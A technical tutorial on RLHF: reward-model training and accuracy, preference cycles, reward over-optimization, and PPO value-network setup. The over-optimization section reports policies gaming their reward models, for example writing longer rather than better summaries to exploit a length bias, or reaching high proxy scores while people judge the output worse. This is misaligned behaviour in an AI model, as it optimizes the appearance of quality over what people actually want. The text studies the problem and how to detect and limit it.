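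Using a fixed score alongside learned ones is riskier. For one Reddit post, Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the SFT model's summary −3.42 and the human-written one −1.66. A summary that never ended would have received a fixed penalty of −1, which is higher than both. Nobody can tell from the scores whether −1.66 reflects a poor summary or a low offset. Averages across different prompts have the same ambiguity, so a rise in mean reward is easiest to interpret when the prompts stay the same.

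### How well the early reward models fit

Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out labelers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on and 50% for random guessing. The small drop suggests that the models learned preferences the labelers largely shared, though one company had screened and instructed all the labelers.

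The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so these figures are better than they look. A reward model could exceed that rate, because a model that always predicted the majority view would match an individual labeler at least as often as another labeler does. If labelers were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, such a model would also reach 72.6%. If all pairs were equally hard, it would reach 83.6%. The best possible accuracy lies between the two, so the reward model may have had little room to improve or as much as 11 points.

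To measure how data and model size affect accuracy, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the ranges they tested, data added roughly 3 points and size added 11. Huang and colleagues later found a similar effect of size with open models, whose accuracy was 62.8% at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion.

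Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% on one batch of labels and 50.8% on another. The training pairs came from 47 combinations of policies and the validation pairs from 241, which means many of the test summaries were of kinds the model had not seen in training.

The researchers were puzzled by the results for labelers' confidence, which was recorded on a scale from 1 to 9. The largest reward model was right 76.5% of the time at confidence 9 and 58.1% at 6, but 79.5% at 1. The scale probably runs from certainty that one summary is better to certainty that the other is. This would also explain why the results include no 5, which would be a tie. If so, the reward model is most accurate where the labelers were surest.

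The Bradley–Terry model also predicts that accuracy rises with the gap between the two responses' scores. The reward model should be right on 69% of pairs with a gap of 0.8 and 95% of pairs with a gap of 3. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy did rise with the gap but didn't match these probabilities well.

### Recent scalar reward models

The design has hardly changed since 2020. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still describes a linear head on the last token and the Bradley–Terry loss as standard, with networks of 350 million to 70 billion parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, uses the same loss on human preference pairs. The table compares its settings with those of earlier projects.

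| Project | Starting network | Training data | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Up to 60,000 four-way choices | 1.77 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 8 or 32 | 1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, 6 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 64 prompts | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | SFT models, 1 to 6.9 billion | 92,858 pairs | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 64 | 1 |
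| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Human preference pairs | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 256 | 1 |

Reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data because they overfit easily. Ouyang and colleagues saw clear deterioration with more passes, and *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports the best results from one. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that further passes can help. The best number therefore seems to depend on the data and the starting model, and each project can find it by testing on held-out comparisons.

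The largest recent gains have come from the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and trained eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People checked a small "gold" set using search engines and other tools. Language models labeled a larger "silver" set, guided by similar examples from the gold set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong.

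The number of new pairs depended on the Bradley–Terry probability $p$ that the reward model assigned to the correct choice. If the model ranked a pair wrongly, the program retrieved up to eight similar pairs. If the model ranked it correctly, the program retrieved up to $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a probability of 0.690 led to three. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The remaining pairs were filtered and labeled automatically. Only a small share of the final labels therefore come directly from people, and the rest come from language models that followed human examples.

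On a benchmark of real human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3 scored 70.6%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 65.3%, slightly above two earlier 70-billion-parameter reward models, which each scored 64.2%. Better data made up for a hundredfold difference in size. The 70.6% isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4%, because the people, prompts and responses were different.

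Malik and colleagues built a harder test with 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues' series, built on Llama 3.1, leads their published ranking with an average of 84.1%, ahead of several much larger language models that write out their judgments. It scored 98.4% at recognizing on-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on math and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

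One part of this test uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. When researchers drop ties, the remaining comparisons include no pairs labeled equally good, so the model gets little direct training on this.

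Researchers have also tried to improve the loss function. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the original, trained with the standard loss, scored higher on average than every variant with a modified loss. They limit this conclusion to that series of models. It fits their other results, in which new data raised accuracy without a change to the loss function.

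### What a single score cannot express

A Bradley–Terry model can't represent every pattern of preferences, even with unlimited data. Its log-odds are differences between scores, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, each gap is about 0.8, and the gap between A and C is about 1.6. The model then predicts that people prefer A to C 83% of the time. If they actually do so only 60% of the time, no set of scores can match all three percentages.

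*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits preferences into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which they can't. In this example, the linear part gives log-odds of 0.40 for A over B, 0.40 for B over C and 0.80 for A over C. The cyclic part adds 0.40 to each of the first two and subtracts 0.40 from the last. People still prefer A to B and C, and B to C, so the order is consistent, but scores can't reproduce the probabilities.

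When the cyclic part dominates, people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores can match these preferences, because they would have to satisfy $R_A > R_B > R_C > R_A$. If each preference holds 69% of the time, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. A labeler might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. Cycles can also arise from pooling the preferences of labelers who are each consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

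*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying such groups of labelers requires rankings of at least three responses. InstructGPT's labelers provided such rankings, but its loss splits them into pairs and sums over the pairs, without recording which ones came from the same ranking.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry form fits exactly if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the preferred distribution to its probability in the rejected one. A response that makes up 3% of the preferred draws and 1% of the rejected ones would score log 3, or about 1.10. This score describes how responses were distributed in the comparison data, which is another reason not to treat it as an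 absolute measure of quality.

General preference models avoid the restriction by scoring pairs. As *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them, the network turns each response into a vector $v$ of length 1 and compares two vectors with a fixed matrix. In two dimensions, the comparison is

$$s(y_i, y_j) = v_i^{\top} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} v_j = \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

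where $\theta$ is the angle of each vector. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the two preference probabilities add up to 1. If A, B and C are at 240, 120 and 0 degrees, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with $s = 0.866$. With no further scaling, the sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 0.70. The full model uses more dimensions and learns how much weight to give each pair of dimensions for a given prompt. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) likewise presents this kind of model as a remedy for cycles that a scalar score rules out.

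PPO needs one number per response, but averaging each response's chances of beating the other two loses the cycle again. Each response wins one comparison with probability 0.70 and loses the other with the same probability, so all three averages are 0.5. Methods built on general preference models therefore treat training as a game between two policies. In this example, the best strategy is to give each response a probability of one third. This approach requires a different training procedure as well as a different reward model.

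Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much of people's disagreement is cyclic rather than ordinary noise. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure this, because tests with one correct response per prompt contain no cycles, and scalar models do well on them.

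## Checking that the reward model can withstand optimization

Held-out accuracy measures a reward model's performance on responses from the same sources as its training data, but PPO moves the policy toward text unlike that data. PPO raises the probability of high-scoring responses, so bad responses that mistakenly score high become more common as training continues. These responses may be so rare in the test set that they barely affect the accuracy.

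Searching for the answer that a reward model scores highest can turn up answers that it scores too highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times and a small reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a score of 0.23. The highest-scoring of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a score of 0.90. A much larger reward model, used as the standard of quality, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34.

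Averaged over many prompts, optimizing against a reward model usually improves responses at first and later makes them worse. In the later stage, called over-optimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while people judge the responses to be getting worse.

### Tests with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty coefficient. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that stayed fairly close to the reference policy produced better summaries than it did. When policies moved farther away, people preferred their summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences. One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy.

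Hand-written metrics have the same problem. The researchers also optimized ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary, by sampling many summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one. Quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched labelers' judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. The reward models still matched labelers' judgments 62% of the time on that policy's summaries.

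To find out what the reward model had learned, the researchers asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But when an improving edit shortened the summary, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

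PPO can easily exploit this length bias, since a policy can write more without writing better. The trained policies did produce longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred these summaries to the human-written ones dropped by about 5 percentage points, though people still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time. The task's 48-token limit presumably limited the damage. Gao and colleagues report that, on InstructGPT's more varied prompts, optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

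### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring the whole curve with human labels would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured the gold score as the policy changed.

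They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ involves no training, and its KL divergence from the initial policy has a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bo}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Even 60,000 samples reach only about 10.

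With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score $G$ well:

$$G_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The score is zero for the initial policy, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The curve for reinforcement learning is infinitely steep at $d = 0$, so it can't be right very close to that point.

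The second curve has slope $a - b\log d - b$, which is zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With the illustrative values $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, this is $d = e^2 = 7.39$, so the gold score peaks at a KL of $d^2 = 54.6$ nats, where it equals 7.39 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.74. By 200 nats it has fallen to 0.50, and by 403 nats the policy is no better than when it started. For any $a$ and $b$, the curve returns to zero at $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the KL of the peak.

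Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose first that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero. Among responses with a given proxy score, the average gold score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy}] = \text{proxy} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

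If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1. This noise makes the gains smaller than they appear, which lowers $a$, but it cannot make the gold score fall. The researchers attribute the fall, and so most of $b$, to text unlike the training data, where the proxy's rules no longer hold. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but extra length might stop helping beyond a certain point.

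Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed in the reinforcement learning runs. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. There was weak evidence that two reward models with equal held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. Held-out tests may therefore be more informative when all the reward models come from the same training set-up.

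The gold model is imperfect. In the riddle, it scored a sentence about potholes at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. The experiments also leave out errors people make when labeling, such as choosing a response that only looks good.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in methods without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fit these results.

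Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that no method can improve the average reward by more than

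$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, and each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats.

The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so for that model the data support slow growth more clearly than they support the exact square-root formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

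These experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no policy training and no human labels. The KL budget doesn't carry over directly to PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization or over-optimization, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. The methods' gold scores were much more alike when compared at the same proxy score.

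### Which measurements predict a good policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after RLHF. Malik and colleagues designed its successor, *RewardBench 2*, partly to make scores a better guide to policy quality. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on math, coding, factual and instruction-following tests, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results.

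The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave similar ones. Some high-scoring reward models gave poor policies when they had been trained from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the policy, or on different prompts. They therefore recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so their comparison doesn't show which reward models would have led to a collapse later.

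*R-Align* (2026) gives an example of such a collapse, comparing two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment before choosing a response. The two had similar benchmark accuracy, and the training reward rose steadily with both. But the policy trained with one kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the policy trained with the other deteriorated sharply.

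Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. In the earlier example, the policy answers "Canberra" with probability 0.7 and "Sydney" with probability 0.3. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the difference between the two logits is

$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times (R_{\text{Canberra}} - R_{\text{Sydney}}).$$

With scores of +1 and −1, the slope is 0.42. With scores of +0.05 and −0.05, the ranking is still perfect, but the slope is only 0.021, so the policy learns slowly. Multiplying all scores by 20 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help a reward model whose scores already vary widely if most of that variation is between responses the policy never writes.

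In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how well a reward model separates the policy's own responses to a prompt by the variance of their scores, called the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time, however accurate the reward model is.

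The experiments used an existing reward model as the ground truth. Other reward models were trained on its labels, and the share of their training pairs sampled from the initial policy varied from model to model. Compressing the ground truth's scores without changing their order produced one more reward model, with perfect accuracy but low variance. All scores were put on a common scale. The table shows some of the results for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy.

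| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed ground truth improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first few passes through the prompts, a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than the ground truth did. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the existing dataset. Its correlation with the average of reward variance and accuracy on both kinds of responses was 0.94. These figures come from a handful of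 reward models, including one built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule.

High reward variance isn't enough either. Among four public reward models, the one least accurate on the original RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave also rose the most during training, but the true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies. Razin and colleagues trained with RLOO and GRPO, so their experiments don't show how well reward variance predicts the results of PPO.

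Other researchers are looking for better benchmarks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by how much it would harm training. This usually predicts the final policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. For responses tailored to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a higher correlation with both best-of-$n$ and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve. None of these scores can replace a test with the policy developers plan to train.

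### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and early stopping

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues sampled responses from the current policy throughout training, sent them to labelers and retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. They had three quarters of the additional labels by halfway through training. On Reddit summaries, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained using only comparisons of the initial model's responses. New comparisons made no clear difference on the style tasks, where 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 20,000.

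The table above suggests why fresh comparisons help. Training on the policy's own responses raised accuracy on those responses from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. Training on a mixture kept most of this benefit without losing accuracy on the existing dataset.

Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough estimate of the gain from using new reward models during training. If developers split training into $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, the final gold score increases by $b\,d \log k$, assuming the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. In the example with a peak of 0.74, two stages would add 0.51. Nobody had tested these assumptions, and the formula must fail for large $k$, because the predicted gain grows without limit.

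New labels can't correct a mistake that the labelers themselves make. The copying in Ziegler and colleagues' Reddit summaries may be an example, since some labelers may have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices but with the labelers on only 46%. Stiennon and colleagues later switched to large batches of comparisons, partly to train and monitor their labelers more closely.

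Another remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. Suppose three models score one response 2.4, 2.1 and −0.9, and another 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The first response has the higher average (1.2 compared with 0.9), but the second has the higher minimum. Using the minimum as the reward discourages the policy from producing responses that only some of the models score highly. Developers can first remove the models' different offsets by subtracting each model's average score over several responses to the same prompt.

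Aouad and colleagues cite two studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimization. The second study concluded that ensembles don't eliminate it. An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, and a length bias in the training data would probably affect all of them. Razin and colleagues suggest that combining reward models could also make very low reward variance less likely, though they didn't test this. Each additional model also adds computation, because it has to score every rollout.

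Early stopping needs no extra networks. Developers save checkpoints at increasing KL from the reference and keep the one that people judge best. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller KL, but the gold score at any given KL was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a larger penalty won't make a poor reward model more reliable, and developers will still need human judgments to find where quality peaks.

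### Checks before and during PPO

*Lecture 9* for Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes how over-optimization usually looks in practice. The run appears healthy and the training reward keeps climbing, but scores on other tests peak and then decline. The following checks can catch this before a run ends.

Before PPO:

- Sample pairs of responses from the SFT model on the prompts planned for PPO, have people compare them, and measure the reward model's accuracy on those pairs.
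- Score several responses to each prompt and check that the scores differ within prompts, since an overall spread may come only from the offsets between prompts.
- Collect pairs in which the better response is the shorter one, and compare the reward model's accuracy on them with people's.
- Run best-of-$n$ with increasing $n$ and have people compare the winners. If quality already falls at a moderate $n$, PPO will probably exploit the same errors when it reaches similar reward model scores.

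During PPO:

- Plot the reward model's score, the KL from the reference and the average response length together, using the same prompts throughout.
- At regular KL intervals, have people compare the policy's responses with the SFT model's. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.
- Label new pairs from the current policy and measure the reward model's accuracy on them. If it has dropped clearly, retrain the reward model before continuing.
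- Keep the checkpoint that people preferred, even if a later one has a higher reward.

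## Setting up and training the value network

The value network predicts the return from an unfinished response, and in RLHF the return includes the KL penalties. Putting the penalized rewards into the definition of the value function gives

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, R(x,y) - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T} \ell_k \;\middle|\; s_t \right].$$

The value network estimates the expected final score minus the penalties still to come, if the current policy finishes the response. Penalties on earlier tokens don't count, because later tokens can't change them.

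Suppose an unfinished response has three possible endings. The reward model would score them 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the policy writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ignoring the penalties, the value is

$$0.5 \times 2.0 + 0.3 \times (-1.0) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

If the reference policy writes the same endings with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, their log-ratios are 0.693, −0.511 and −0.223. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, these average 0.149 nats, so at a $\beta$ of 0.05 the penalties lower the value by 0.007. This average is a KL divergence between two distributions over endings, which is never negative, so the penalties can never raise the value. They can lower it more over a whole response. If the policy is 20 nats from the reference, the value at the prompt is one point below the expected score.

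Correct values must also be consistent with one another. If the next token decides between the first ending and the other two, the value moves to either 2.0 or −0.4, each with probability 0.5. The average of these is 0.8, the value before the token. Apart from the penalties, a correct value can rise or fall at any token, but its average change is zero.

### A forecast that depends on the policy

The reward model stays fixed during PPO, but the right forecast from a given prefix changes with the policy, as it did when "Canberra" became more likely. The change can be large. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model trained by Huang and colleagues scored two summaries of one Reddit post, giving −3.42 to the 1-billion-parameter SFT model's summary and 2.87 to the one from the PPO policy of the same size. If these summaries were typical of the two policies, the expected score for that post rose by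 about 6.3 points during training.

A value therefore reflects how well the policy is likely to finish the text, rather than the quality of the text so far. A well-written opening has a low value if the policy usually finishes it badly. Huang and colleagues describe a trained value network as a reward model for each token. This description is right about the output format but omits that the values depend on the policy.

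*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) proposes training a value model on the preference data before reinforcement learning and then freezing it. It argues that learning values during PPO is redundant because no new reward information arrives after people finish comparing responses. The reward model and the policy together determine every value, but the policy keeps changing during PPO, so a frozen value network can stay accurate only if those changes are small or it has some way to account for them.

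A pass-or-fail reward makes the value easier to interpret. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) uses a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value is the probability that the policy's continuation succeeds. If the rewards are +1 and −1, a success probability of $p$ gives a value of $2p - 1$, so the 0.4 in the Australian example corresponds to a 70% chance of a correct answer. A learned reward has no fixed range and a different offset for each prompt, so values based on it can't be read as probabilities.

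### Reading a value at every token

The value network takes the prompt and the response joined together, as Huang and colleagues found in OpenAI's 2019 code. Its scalar head outputs a value at every position. The value before a token must come from the previous position, because the hidden vector at the token's own position already depends on that token. For the first token of the response, the value comes from the position of the last prompt token.

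Reading the value one position too late removes the learning signal. In the Australian example, the value is 0.4 before the city name and −1 after "Sydney". The outcome is also −1, so subtracting the earlier value gives −1.4, which shows that "Sydney" was a bad choice. Subtracting the later value gives zero, and the same mistake gives zero for "Canberra".

The program needs no prediction after the end-of-sequence token, where the value is zero, and it leaves padding out of the loss.

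### Squared error against returns

The usual loss, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) give it in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, is the mean squared difference between prediction and return:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(V(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\right].$$

Each rollout supplies only one of the possible endings, but squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average return. For the three endings above, the expected loss of a prediction $v$ is

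$$(v - 0.8)^2 + 1.71,$$

where 1.71 is the variance of the scores. A perfect prediction therefore still has a loss of 1.71. A high value loss can mean poor predictions or just varied outcomes, and the number alone doesn't distinguish them.

The value network's training data requires no human labeling. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on 92,858 labeled pairs, while their PPO runs generated a million responses, each with a target at every token. But the targets within a response are far from independent. Wang and colleagues point out that when the only reward comes at the end, every position in a response has the same target, even though the true values differ. The network can learn these differences only from many responses, and since long prefixes rarely occur twice, it has to generalize from similar text.

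The way a program averages the loss also affects how much weight each response gets. Wang and colleagues divide the total loss by the number of response tokens in the batch, so a 500-token response has ten times the weight of a 50-token one.

With a learned reward, the targets within a response differ slightly because of the KL penalties. Huang and colleagues published a log of the rewards and values for one summary. The end-of-sequence token received the reward model's score of 4.50, and the other tokens received only their KL penalties. The table combines that score with illustrative log-ratios for the last few tokens and uses the $\beta$ of 0.05 from the experiments.

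| Position | 4 before the end | 3 before | 2 before | 1 before | End of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (illustrative) | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reward | −0.060 | +0.020 | −0.030 | −0.005 | 4.500 |
| Return | 4.425 | 4.485 | 4.465 | 4.495 | 4.500 |

The rewards are close to zero until the last token, while the returns are nearly constant. A good value network's predictions for this summary would start at the score the policy typically earns for the post. They would then move toward 4.50 as the text made a high score more likely, usually well before the last token.

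### Targets that include the network's own predictions

Many PPO programs use a modified target in place of the plain return. It mixes in the value network's own later predictions, a practice called bootstrapping. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the mix, and working backward from the end of the response, the target is

$$\hat{G}_t = r_t + (1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,\hat{G}_{t+1}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the value network's target is the observed return. Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. set $\lambda$ to 0.95. Suppose a 53-token response scores 2.0, there are no penalties, and the network predicts 0.8 at every position. The target is 2.0 for the last token and 1.94 for the one before it, but only 0.88 for the first token, where the final score has a weight of 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or about 0.07.

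Bootstrapped targets vary less from one rollout to the next, but they pass on the network's errors. Information about the outcome also reaches early tokens slowly, because the predictions near the end must improve first. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) recommend a $\lambda$ of 1 for the value network's targets. They argue that a final score doesn't accumulate noise over many steps the way rewards in games and robot simulations do, and that fitting values by squared error tolerates noise better than updating the policy does. Their experiments used long math solutions scored by a checker. The case for a $\lambda$ of 1 is weaker for a 53-token summary, because some of the score reaches the first token directly even when $\lambda$ is slightly lower.

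### Limiting each change

PPO programs usually compute the targets once per batch and then make several passes over it. To prevent the network from fitting one noisy batch too closely, many programs clip the change in each prediction. With $V_{\text{old}}$ as the prediction before the first pass, the clipped prediction is

$$V_{\text{clip}} = V_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{clip}\big(V - V_{\text{old}},\, -\epsilon_V,\, \epsilon_V\big),$$

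and the loss, in the form that ApXML's *PPO Variants for Enhancing RLHF Performance* gives, is

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\Big(\big(V - \hat{G}\big)^2,\ \big(V_{\text{clip}} - \hat{G}\big)^2\Big)\right].$$

For example, the old prediction might be 0.5, the target 2.0 and the limit 0.2. If the new prediction is 0.9, it is clipped to 0.7. The squared error is 1.21 without clipping and 1.69 with it, and the loss uses the larger. The clipped error no longer depends on the new prediction, so this token contributes no gradient. If the new prediction instead moves away from the target, to 0.1, the unclipped error of 3.61 is larger than the clipped error of 2.89, so the gradient still pushes the prediction back up.

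The limit is in units of reward, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Huang and colleagues used 0.2, while their reward models' scores had standard deviations of roughly 1.4 to 1.9 on the validation data. At 0.2 per batch, moving a prediction by 5.5 points takes about 28 batches. That is a small part of a run with nearly 2,000 batches, but a long time for the policy to learn from wrong values. With rewards of 0 and 1, the same limit would let a prediction cross the whole range in five batches.

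The documentation for Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists the same default of 0.2. The trainer logs the average value loss and the fraction of value updates that the clip affects. If this fraction stays high after the first part of a run, the limit is probably too tight for the reward's scale.

### A separate learning rate

The value network can often use a higher learning rate than the policy, because its updates don't directly change the text, whereas large policy updates can damage the language model. Zheng and colleagues used 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 1.65 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or 3.3 times as much, for its value network. Yuan and colleagues used 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for the policy and 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for the value network on math problems graded by a checker. Separate rates aren't essential, though, since Huang and colleagues successfully trained both networks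 at 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Hugging Face also uses this rate for both networks by default, but users can supply their own optimizer.

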